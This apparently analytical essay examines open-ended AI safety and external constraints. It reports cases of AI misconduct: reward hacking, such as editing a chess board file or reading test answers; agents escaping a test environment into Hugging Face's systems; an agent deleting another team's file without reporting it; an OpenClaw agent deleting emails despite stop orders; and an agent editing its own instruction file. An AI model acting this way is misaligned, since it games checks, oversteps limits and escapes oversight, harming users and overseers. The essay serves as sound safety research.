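Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020), in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, distinguish three things that can come apart when people search for capable agents:

- the ideal objective, which is what the designers really want, including that nobody gets hurt;
- the explicit incentives, which are what the algorithm actually selects or rewards;
- the agent incentives, which are what the resulting agents pursue.

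The designers of an ordinary image classifier want accuracy and reward accuracy, so their goal and the explicit incentive are nearly the same. In open-ended search, the explicit incentive is more like a guess about which conditions will eventually produce what the designers want. For example, someone who hopes to evolve intelligence may select only for survival and reproduction. Ecoffet and colleagues compare this designer to the regulator of an economy, who influences it indirectly, and they expect such indirect influence to make safety harder.

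They illustrate the dilemma with two imaginary societies. In one, scientists study whatever they like and share everything, including better ways to make weapons. In the other, a central agency decides what scientists study and who they can share it with, which is safer but probably makes progress much slower.

Attempts to steer biological evolution have had mixed results. Breeders produced tame foxes in only 30 generations, so people can reshape what an open-ended process has produced. But an attempt to increase honey production led to "killer bees", and the cane toads that people released in Australia did great ecological damage without solving the intended problem. For computer systems, Ecoffet and colleagues suggest measuring predictability directly. Researchers would run a search for a while, copy it, continue the copies with different random numbers and see how far they diverge. In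 Szeider's experiments with language-model agents, the agents took up projects in all six runs of the two OpenAI models, which hints that some broad patterns would repeat.

Ecoffet and colleagues also question whether agents should always share the incentives of the process that produced them. Humans use birth control and care about justice and art, although evolution selected them only for reproducing. By contrast, a very powerful agent tied to a slightly wrong objective could be disastrous, the standard example being a machine that uses up the planet's resources to make paperclips. The human example is not very reassuring, however, because humans are judging the outcome by human values, and an agent that departed from its designers' incentives might do things that people would hate.

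### A safety check that goes out of date

Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents*, put the case for caution into formulas. They use the definition by Hughes and colleagues, in which an observer watches a system produce one artifact after another. Let Mₜ be what the observer has learned by time t, and let h(A) be the harm that artifact A does. The observer's estimate of the risk is

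Rₜ(A) = E[h(A) | Mₜ]

and the artifact is acceptably safe if this is no higher than a threshold ε. A safety certificate fails if there are times t < t′ < t* for which

Rₜ(Aₜ′) ≤ ε and Rₜ(Aₜ*) > ε.

Suppose a system designs a series of chemicals. Harm is 1 if a chemical is toxic and 0 otherwise, and the threshold is a 1% risk of toxicity. A reviewer estimates the risk at 0.2% for the next design and 3% for a design fifty steps later. The next design passes, but the reviewer can't extend that approval to the whole series.

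Sheth and colleagues argue that open-ended systems are especially prone to this:

1. By the novelty condition, an observer whose knowledge stops at time t will always find some later artifact harder to predict.
2. The observer therefore can't foresee which later artifacts will be dangerous.
3. A traditional reinforcement learning system has a fixed reward, so people can expect it to favour high-reward courses of action over low-reward ones. An open-ended system lacks this anchor.
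4. An open-ended system's aims can also change, so a test of whether it fits human values can go out of date too. The formula is the same, with a measure of misalignment in place of risk.

They add that a small change early in a run of such a system can have cascading effects, so investigators may be unable to reproduce a harmful behaviour or find its cause.

### Does danger follow from novelty?

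The novelty condition concerns an observer who has stopped learning, but safety reviewers can keep watching. Suppose that artifact T carries T − t bits of surprise for someone who has seen the first t artifacts. This system is novel because the surprise grows without limit for anyone who stops at t, and it is learnable because seeing more artifacts makes any later one less surprising. A reviewer who stopped ten steps ago gave the current artifact a probability of about one in a thousand. A reviewer who has seen everything up to the previous step gave it 50%, and will do equally well at every later step if they keep watching.

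Even this reviewer couldn't keep up with some other open-ended systems. If the surprise is T² − t² bits, both conditions still hold, but the surprise of the next artifact keeps growing. A system can therefore meet the definition whether or not attentive reviewers can keep up. Hughes and colleagues call open-ended systems "increasingly unpredictable by design", but they also point out that if people could no longer understand a system's artifacts, the system would no longer be learnable for them, and so would no longer be open-ended from their perspective.

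There is a smaller gap in the mathematics. Sheth and colleagues restate novelty as a fall in the average probability that the observer gives to what happens, but average surprise can rise without average probability falling. If the observer always gives an artifact a probability of 50%, the average surprise is 1 bit. If the observer gives it 99% half the time and 10% the other half, the average surprise rises to 1.67 bits, but the average probability also rises, to 54.5%. This barely affects the argument, since a rise in average surprise is already a loss of predictability.

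A bigger problem is that novelty doesn't imply harm. A system that composed increasingly surprising piano pieces could meet the novelty condition forever while h stayed at zero. Sheth and colleagues acknowledge that their result about misalignment requires a measure of human values in addition to novelty and learnability. The result about risk needs a similar extra premise, that some of the new artifacts are harmful.

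The risk formula also misses the most worrying case, in which the reviewer rates a later artifact as safe and it then does harm. Both of the formula's estimates use the same Mₜ, so it describes only a later artifact that the reviewer already expects to be dangerous. Novelty makes the reviewer more likely to wrongly rate an artifact as safe, because old knowledge becomes a poorer guide. This part of the argument is convincing, and it applies to any system that keeps changing after its safety test, including one that keeps training on a constant reward.

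### Predictable results and unpredictable means

An open-ended system can have a fixed objective, although Sheth and colleagues write as though such systems had none. Under the definition they adopt, AlphaGo is open-ended for strong human players, and its reward never changed. That definition's novelty condition means that AlphaGo's future play is still hard to predict for an observer who has stopped learning, so the fixed reward gave no protection against this kind of unpredictability.

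A fixed reward can make a system's results predictable without making its actions predictable. A spectator can be confident that AlphaGo will beat an amateur without knowing where it will play next. That uncertainty is harmless in Go because the rules limit AlphaGo to placing stones on a board. An agent that works on a computer has far more ways to reach its goal. Suppose it gets a reward of 1 for freeing disk space. It could delete its own temporary files, compress some old ones or delete a colleague's work. All three earn the same reward, so its owner can predict that the disk will have more free space, but not which method the agent will use.

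To predict a system's behavior from its reward, people also need to know which actions score highest, and designers are sometimes wrong about this. Ecoffet and colleagues give the example of a robotic vacuum cleaner that is rewarded for collecting dirt and might puncture its own bag and collect the same dirt repeatedly. Anyone who knew about this trick could predict it from the reward, but a designer who had thought of it would have written a different reward.

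### Specification gaming

The vacuum cleaner is an example of specification gaming, also called reward hacking, which means scoring well on the stated objective in a way its designers did not want. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) describes it as satisfying a task's checks while violating its intent.

Palisade Research tested language models by telling them to win a chess game against Stockfish, an engine they could not beat. According to *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026), OpenAI's o3 never won by ordinary play and hacked its environment in 88% of runs, for example by editing the file that stored the board. An older model, o1-preview, attempted a hack in 36% of 123 runs. Although the objective was short, clear and fixed, o3 pursued it by a method nobody had meant to allow.

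This matters more in higher-stakes environments. In July 2026, a group of OpenAI's agents escaped from a controlled test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation. The Ukrainian news report *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (InternetUA, 2026) describes the incident.

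An agent can still game its reward when an intrinsic reward replaces the task reward. For example, an agent rewarded for curiosity can collect that reward by watching a noisy television instead of exploring as its designers intended.

### Keeping the skill and losing the goal

An agent can also go wrong when its reward is correct. In goal misgeneralisation, it keeps its skills in a new environment but pursues a goal that matched the intended one only in training.

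The best-known demonstration is *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), by Langosco, Koch and colleagues. It uses CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps through computer-generated levels. The agent got a reward for reaching a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent still avoided obstacles skilfully but often ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

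"Get the coin" and "go to the right-hand end" earned exactly the same reward throughout training, so the reward gave the agent no reason to learn one rather than the other. In Ecoffet and colleagues' terms, the explicit incentive was right and the agent incentive was wrong. The agent adapted well in the ordinary sense that it kept its skills, but this made the mistake more complete, because without those skills it would not have reached the end of the level.

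Training on more varied levels made agents much more likely to go for the coin, even though the reward stayed the same. The researchers placed the coin randomly in just a small share of the levels.

An automatic curriculum might find such levels without designers specifying them. An agent that heads for the far end of a level gets a reward of 0 if the coin is off its usual path, when it could have got 1, so its regret is 1. Its regret is close to zero if the coin is at the end. A teacher that maximises regret would therefore choose levels where the coin is off the path, and *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) pursues this idea. But the teacher can do this only if the designers make the coin's position a free parameter. Otherwise, every level it can build rewards both goals equally.

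### How often current agents cheat

Gray Swan, a security startup, publishes the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that measure how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. According to Faisal's *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (2026), each model faces 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary. In one case, an agent that was supposed to free space in a shared cache deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using, then finished without filing a report.

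The table shows the share of runs in which the agent cheated, for eight of the 20 models. The figures for the Claude models, Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash come from InternetUA, and the rest from Gray Swan's own page.

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
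| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

Given a fixed, stated task, some models almost never cheated and others cheated most of the time. All the models faced the same scenarios, so the differences must come from the models and how their developers trained them.

More detailed instructions do help. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions and audited all 1,518 runs. With the basic instructions, the models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average, but solved only 26.1% without cheating. Some searched the internet for published solutions, and others read the answer from the testing system's files. When the instructions listed what was forbidden and warned that cheating meant failure, the rate of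 cheating fell from 33.0% to 8.5%. Eight models still passed some tasks by cheating under the strictest instructions, and four cheated more often when told not to. The cheating also shifted from web searches, which the instructions named, towards probing the testing system.

Real rates of cheating may be higher than tests suggest. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses a language model to look for cheating in its evaluation records, and treats the results as lower bounds because the model can miss cases. Efroni's solution is to plant known loopholes in the tasks so that a program can reliably detect whether an agent has used one.

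These studies show that an external objective doesn't prevent cheating. None of them tested an open-ended agent, so we can't conclude from them that one would cheat less. To compare the two, researchers could train some copies of a model on a fixed set of tasks and others on tasks the copies choose themselves, then test them all on the same held-out tasks with planted loopholes.

### From cheating to other misbehaviour

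Cheating in training can lead to worse behaviour elsewhere. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model information about ways to cheat, then trained it on real coding tasks with exploitable tests. As it learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in ways the training had never rewarded, such as sabotaging code for safety research. This wider misbehaviour largely disappeared when the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable. So the misbehaviour seems to have depended on what the model learned about its own conduct as well as on which actions earned reward. According to InternetUA, an Anthropic study from August 2026 also found that models that learned to cheat in training later misbehaved in more serious ways.

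Agents can learn to cheat from one another without further training. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments on 20,111 agents built from six leading models. The agents could see a shared record of their teammates' work. When Vaid told them that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before the record contained anything to copy. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated. Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labeled as rejected.

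The cheating also carried over to new problems. When Vaid gave agents a different problem and an empty record, 70% of those that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had earlier seen an empty record. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

Sheth and colleagues warn that one risk of open-ended systems is that agents that behave well individually can produce harmful results together. Vaid's agents are an example, because many rarely cheated when they worked alone. But they were working on assigned problems with a fixed test, so the danger seems to come from letting agents learn from each other, whether or not they choose their own goals. Vaid's experiments are also evidence against the idea that groups of agents will naturally regulate themselves, a hope that Sheth and colleagues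 discuss and reject.

### Two incidents with autonomous agents

Sheth and colleagues accept that fully open-ended systems are not yet in wide use. They see early signs of the risks in incidents with OpenClaw, a program that lets a language model act on a user's computer for long periods.

In February 2026 Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, asked an OpenClaw agent to suggest which emails to archive or delete, and to do nothing until she approved. The agent started deleting emails without her approval. Yue said the same arrangement had worked in a small test inbox, where she had used it for weeks, according to Fortune (2026). Her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction. In compaction, OpenClaw replaces older parts of a long conversation with a summary, because a language model can process only a limited amount of text at once (Daily Star, *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec,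 deletes emails without permission*). In this case the summary left out Yue's instruction to wait.

Accounts of the damage differ. Fortune reports that the agent deleted her entire inbox, while Çıtak (2026), in *Meta head Summer Yue loses 200+ emails to rogue OpenClaw agent*, reports that she lost more than 200 emails. The title of AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* mentions only an attempt to delete emails.

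The cause is not entirely clear either. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes Yue saying she had earlier removed every instruction to "be proactive" that she could find, but might have missed something. On his weblog, Simon Willison describes a screenshot in which Yue sends three orders to stop within about two minutes while the agent carries on. Compaction doesn't obviously explain this, because the orders were new and should not have been among the older text that OpenClaw summarised.

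Open-endedness explains little of this. Yue had set the task, and the agent kept pursuing it after losing the rule that limited its actions. A program incapable of novelty would have done the same if it had the same memory and access to her email. Long-running autonomy is a better explanation, because a short session would not have filled the agent's memory. The agent also failed to adapt, since it had followed the rule in a small inbox but broke it in a larger one.

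The second incident is closer to what Sheth and colleagues fear. They report that an OpenClaw agent set up a nightly job that added instructions to SOUL.md, the file that guides its behaviour, and that people noticed the change in its behaviour only two weeks later. Their source is a single post by CrewClaw about setting permissions for such agents, so the evidence is much weaker than for the deleted emails. If the report is accurate, an earlier safety check would have gone out of date because the agent's instructions had changed, but nobody measured whether its later behaviour was novel and learnable. A fixed objective in the same file would not have helped, since the agent could have edited that too.

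User reports suggest that self-modification is rare compared with destructive actions. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 complaints about AI agents from public posts. A language model sorted them into overlapping categories, with destructive actions in 17.2%, reward hacking in 6.0% and self-modification in 0.7%. Nobody has verified the reports, and self-modification may be undercounted because people are more likely to notice missing emails than an extra line in a settings file.

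OpenClaw is also the main example for Sheth and colleagues' broader claim that improving any two of speed, novelty and safety must make the third worse. Within 60 days of its launch, it had more than 300,000 users, its public registry held over 5,400 add-on "skills", and an audit had found 512 vulnerabilities there. Fast growth often leads to insecure add-ons in ordinary software too. The example shows that security fell behind here, but not that the trade-off is unavoidable.

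### Open-ended search as a way to find failures

Some researchers think open-ended methods can improve safety, because a search for variety can uncover failures that a fixed set of tests would miss. For example, Samvelyan's map of a football pitch recorded the situations where a trained program played badly. The adversarial search that beat versions of AlphaZero exposed a weakness in programs that had trained on a fixed and correct reward. Others have applied the same approach to language models, using one model to write many different kinds of attack on another. Developers can then train the systems on these failures, much as extra coin positions helped in CoinRun.

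Sheth and colleagues call this "an important positive case" for open-ended methods, but argue that the same mechanisms can produce failures that are harder to predict once a system develops beyond its test conditions.

Both positions can be right, because they concern different uses. The first is about an open-ended search that runs inside a test environment and looks for faults in a model that stays the same. The search produces a list of failures for people to examine, and it can do little damage if the environment is secure. The reply is about releasing a system that keeps changing while it acts in the world.

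The search for failures also depends on a fixed test of whether the model under attack has failed. Failure is easy to detect in football, where the score shows which side is doing better. It is harder to detect in a language model's advice, because a wrong answer can look convincing, and the search misses any failure that the test counts as a success.

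## Which external constraints does an open-ended learner still need?

A goal specifies what a system should achieve, while a constraint limits how it may act or what it may learn from. For example, the owner of an agent that frees disk space could run it under an account that has no permission to delete other people's files. This narrows the agent's choices without changing its goal, and the same permissions can stay in place if the owner later gives it a different job.

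A learner's goal and its constraints can vary separately. In Pu and colleagues' self-play experiment, the model learned Python under three different combinations of rewards as long as the data gate stayed strict. Summer Yue's email agent, by contrast, kept its goal but lost its constraint.

### A limit on average cost

Constrained reinforcement learning builds a limit into the training problem. Alongside the reward, the environment returns a cost, such as 1 for each collision. Training then looks for the policy π that solves

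maximise R(π) subject to C(π) ≤ d

where R is the average total reward, C is the average total cost, and d is a limit that people set.

Suppose a delivery robot has two policies. The fast one earns 10 per trip and causes 0.30 collisions on average. The careful one earns 6 and causes 0.05. If the limit is 0.10 collisions and the robot must pick one policy, it has to pick the careful one.

A designer could instead subtract a penalty of λ from the reward for each collision. The careful policy then scores higher only if 6 − 0.05λ exceeds 10 − 0.30λ, which requires a λ above 16, so a penalty of 20 is enough. But if customers start paying twice as much per delivery, the rewards become 20 and 12 and the penalty has to exceed 32, so a robot trained with a penalty of 20 goes back to driving fast. The limit of 0.10 rules out the fast policy at both prices.

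Because the limit applies to an average, the robot can also exploit it by mixing the policies. If it drives fast on one trip in five, it averages exactly 0.10 collisions per trip and earns 6.8. An owner who wants every trip to be careful has to apply the limit to each trip.

The constraint reduces the robot's reward. It may also keep the robot from ever finding a policy that is both fast and safe, because a robot that rarely drives fast gets little practice at it. Someone also has to decide which harms to count. Sheth and colleagues point to research on safe exploration in reinforcement learning as a model for open-ended systems, but they don't test it on such a system.

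### Exploring close to safe behaviour

A robot that learns from collisions must have some before it can learn to avoid them. Sheth and colleagues therefore suggest keeping exploration within a small distance ε of behaviour that people already know to be safe. The system could reject riskier candidate behaviours by using statistical estimates of uncertainty or a language model as a judge.

The safe region can grow as the robot tests its edges, but it can't extend across an unsafe gap. For example, a walking robot might be safe at 1 metre per second and allowed to try speeds up to 0.2 higher than any it has already mastered. If it falls at every speed between 2 and 2.5, it will never discover an excellent gait at 3. Novelty search solved Lehman and Stanley's hard maze by keeping robots that a cautious search would have thrown away. The distance measure can also mislead, since two computer commands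 that differ by one character may have very different effects.

Ecoffet and colleagues treat it as an open question whether a search can find good solutions without ever trying a catastrophic one. They propose two tests but report no results for either. In the harder test, a search must fill certain cells of a MAP-Elites grid with high-scoring solutions without finding any solutions that fall in forbidden cells. In the easier one, novelty search must find as many new policies as possible without ever running one that crashes into a wall.

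Most researchers avoid the problem by letting agents crash in simulation, which postpones some of the danger. Ecoffet and colleagues expect many near-term risks to come from agents that fail when they move from a simulator to the real world. They suggest rehearsing this move inexpensively by training agents in a crude simulator and testing them in a more accurate one.

### Minimum standards and limits on change

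A minimal criterion is a condition that a candidate must meet to stay in the search. POET uses one to discard new courses that are too hard or too easy for the walker. Unlike a fitness score, a minimal criterion doesn't rank the candidates that pass, so it can exclude unacceptable ones without pulling the rest towards a single goal. Sheth and colleagues propose adding safety conditions to such criteria, but again report no experiment.

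A stricter safety criterion limits the search more. If every version of a program has to pass every safety test, the search discards any version that fails halfway through a redesign, even if the next version would have passed.

Sheth and colleagues also propose complexity or novelty budgets, which limit how much each artifact may differ from the one before. Such a budget would help with systems that change too fast for even an attentive reviewer to follow. In the previous section's first numerical example, each new artifact carried 1 bit of surprise for a reviewer who had seen all the earlier ones. In the second, artifact T carried T² − (T − 1)², or 2T − 1, bits. A budget of 20 bits would never restrict the first system but would stop the second at its eleventh artifact, which carries 21 bits.

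The second system would have to slow down or break its discoveries into smaller steps. Small steps can still add up to a large change, and even one small step can be harmful, so the budget only gives reviewers time to look. Nobody has measured how much safety the budget would add.

### People as selectors

People can also choose which candidates survive, as visitors to Picbreeder did. Ecoffet and colleagues cite an experiment in which human choices made novelty search more efficient. Whether human selection also makes the results safer is an open question.

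The main drawback of human review is the time it takes. According to Sheth and colleagues, FunSearch, a Google DeepMind program that evolves code, needed about a million iterations to find a useful rule for packing items into bins. Reviewing each one for a minute would take a person more than eight years of full-time work. To reduce the human attention needed, Ecoffet and colleagues suggest training a model of human preferences to guide the search, and Sheth and colleagues suggest cheap monitors that check everything and pass doubtful cases to more expensive ones. People then depend on the model or monitor to detect what matters.

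### Knowing that learning has occurred

Because a safety check can go out of date, Sheth and colleagues want continuous evaluation, with benchmarks that change as the system does. But when the test changes, a score that rises from 60% to 70% could mean the learner improved or that the new questions were easier.

Automatic curricula make it harder to tell whether a learner is improving. A curriculum that selects tasks by learnability score keeps choosing ones that the learner solves about half the time, so a learner that improves every week and one that learns nothing could both show a success rate of 50%. To tell them apart, researchers need some tasks that stay the same. They would need these tasks for reliability even if the learner could do no harm.

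The fixed tasks also have to stay out of training, or the learner may improve only on those tasks. Running them takes computing time that could have gone into learning, and they miss skills that nobody thought to test. For example, if a robot is tested only on mazes, its scores won't show that it has learned to climb.

### A program that edits its own code

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, built a system that improves coding agents by having them rewrite themselves. Each agent consists of a language model, whose weights never change, and the surrounding code that gives it tools and instructions. The name comes from the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that would change itself only after proving the change beneficial. Such proofs are impossible in practice, so the Darwin Gödel Machine tests each change instead:

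1. It picks a parent from an archive of agents, favouring those with high scores and few offspring. Every agent has some chance.
2. The parent analyses its own test results, proposes a new feature and edits its own code to add it.
3. The system tests the new agent on coding tasks, starting with ten and giving more to agents that do well.
4. The new agent joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code. Otherwise the system discards it.

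The last step is a minimal criterion. One run produced 80 new agents. It took about two weeks on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software problems in Python. The second benchmark, Polyglot, covers several programming languages.

| Test | Starting agent | Best agent found |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, after evolving on it | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| Polyglot, on the 50 tasks used in the run | 14.0% | 38.0% |
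| Polyglot, on the full benchmark | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| Polyglot, after evolving on SWE-bench | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| SWE-bench, after evolving on Polyglot | 20.0% | 24.5% |
| SWE-bench, with a newer language model | 19.0% | 59.5% |

The two held-out benchmark results show immediate adaptation, though the gain from Polyglot to SWE-bench was small. The Polyglot figures also show why a system needs a test beyond the one used to select its agents. The best agent scored 38.0% on the 50 tasks that helped select it, but 30.7% on the full benchmark. Picking the highest of many noisy scores favours agents that scored well partly by chance.

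Two control runs did worse. When the original agent made all the modifications, improvement soon slowed. When the system always modified its latest version and kept no archive, one bad change made later progress harder. The best SWE-bench agent had two ancestors that scored lower than their own parents, so a rule that kept only improvements would have discarded its lineage. This is evidence that an archive with a low bar for survival preserves weaker agents that lead to better ones.

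Zhang and colleagues kept much outside the agents' control, including the benchmarks, the archive and the rule for choosing parents. The agents ran in a sandbox, an isolated environment with time limits, and the archive recorded every change to their code. The researchers found no harmful behaviour, but agents confined to coding tasks had little opportunity for it. For future systems, the researchers suggest a part that can evaluate and halt the rest of the system, and that the system can't modify.

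Some external constraints may not need to stay fixed. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), two other systems, Hyperagents and Gödel Agent, can also edit the procedure they use to modify themselves. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, that guides its search by measuring how productive a whole line of descent is. Changing how a system searches is different from changing the test of whether the search worked.

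### A different goal for every user

AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, uses language models to improve programs. In *AlphaEvolve*, Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) explain that people define "What?" and the system works out "How?". The user supplies a starting program, marks the parts that may change and writes an evaluator, a function that gives each candidate one or more scores. Language models propose edits, the evaluator scores the results, and a database partly based on MAP-Elites stores good and varied programs for later edits to build on.

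AlphaEvolve's goal changes with every user, but the evaluator stays outside the system's control. The system found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the previous best method, which dated from 1969. On more than 50 mathematical problems, it matched the best known construction in about 75% of cases and beat it in about 20%. It also sped up a component used to train Google's Gemini models by an average of 23%, which cut total training time by 1%. For that task, the researchers guided the search with half of the input sizes and tested the result on the other half.

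Google's data centres provide a good example of a constraint that limits a learner only a little. AlphaEvolve wrote a new rule for choosing which machine should run each job, and the rule recovered an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources. The rule can only rank machines that the scheduler has already found capable of running the job, so a bad rule could waste capacity but couldn't send a job to a machine without enough memory. Before Google adopted the rule, Novikov and colleagues also tested it on recent workloads that the search had not used.

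AlphaEvolve's dependence on an evaluator limits which problems it can work on and can make them slow to set up. Novikov and colleagues exclude problems that require manual experiments, because no program can score the answers. Even in mathematics, where *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) notes that the user typically provides the evaluator, writing a good one can be slow. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts spent many months discovering which constraints and rewards led AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. They often learned what they wanted only by seeing what the system produced. Google now offers AlphaEvolve to all its cloud customers, according to Tamulevičius, one of its engineers, and they will face the same difficulty.

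### Independent validation

In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) surveyed 1,250 papers and found the same dependence on evaluators throughout. They distinguish systems that improve against a fixed, external evaluator from systems that also change their own criteria for improvement. Nearly all the papers describe systems of the first kind, usually with a person auditing the results.

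The survey ranks evaluators from strongest to weakest, starting with formal proof checkers and ending with a model's unaided assessment of its own work. Systems with stronger evaluators tend to show greater improvement, while systems that reward themselves often learn to exploit their own evaluators. Researchers have responded by moving away from unaided self-correction, and almost every new self-correction system in the survey uses an external check, such as running the code.

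This pattern is a correlation, and subjects with strong checkers, such as mathematics and programming, may also be easier to improve in for other reasons. However, the data-gate experiment shows that removing a check can by itself cause collapse. Chen and colleagues also note that they can see only what the leading laboratories publish. Finally, having a strong checker doesn't determine what is worth checking, since a proof checker can confirm a theorem that nobody needed.

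A second survey with the same main title, by Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026), likewise identifies feedback quality and independent validation as central constraints. It finds that systems can keep useful changes and, in limited settings, get better at producing more of them. The studies it covers don't yet demonstrate self-improvement that is unrestricted or reliably accelerates. To show acceleration, researchers would have to compare gains over several rounds on the same scale, which again requires a test that the system doesn't control.

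### Must safety cost speed or novelty?

Sheth and colleagues claim that gains in any two of speed, novelty and safety must come at the expense of the third. Speed here is the rate at which a system produces artifacts, and safety includes keeping to constraints as well as avoiding harm. They call the trade-off structural, but so far they have only asserted it, without a derivation or an experiment.

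The claim is too strong to hold universally. A laboratory that replaces a slow, unreliable safety check with a fast, accurate one can gain speed and safety without losing novelty. For a system that already does as well as possible on speed, safety and novelty, the claim is true by definition, just as it would be for the price, weight and strength of a bicycle.

A weaker version is plausible when people do the checking. If a reviewer needs 10 minutes for a familiar kind of design and an hour for a new kind, they can check 48 familiar designs or 8 new ones in an eight-hour day. A company that wants 48 new designs a day has to hire more reviewers or accept hastier reviews. But how much review time novelty adds depends on the type of constraint. The limit on AlphaEvolve's scheduling rule takes no extra review time, however unusual the rule is.

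Researchers could measure the trade-off by running the same open-ended search with the same computing budget under looser and stricter constraints, then counting the artifacts it produces and assessing how novel and harmful they are. Sheth and colleagues want more freedom in art and games than in drug discovery, and these measurements would help decide how much freedom each use should have.

### Rules that apply to every task

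Microsoft's draft Humanist Code of Conduct for its AI models, published in September 2026, sets limits that apply whatever the task. The draft is 37 pages long (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). Its overriding objective is that humans keep meaningful control over AI (Woollacott, 2026, *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development*). It prohibits models from helping with chemical or biological weapons, generating violent or sexually explicit content, carrying out offensive cyber operations or trying to evade human oversight.

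A system that sets its own tasks could follow the same rules. The direct drawback is that some tasks will go unfinished. There is no evidence yet of how well the rules work, because Microsoft had not used the draft in training at the time of publication. The company planned to revise the draft after a public consultation and use the new version to guide its models from 2027.

Training a model to follow a rule doesn't guarantee that it will, and a rule in a prompt can disappear, as Yue's instruction did. Software outside the model can enforce some limits more reliably. If Yue's agent had been able to read her email but not delete it, losing her instruction would not have damaged her inbox. But she would then have had to delete the emails she approved for deletion herself.
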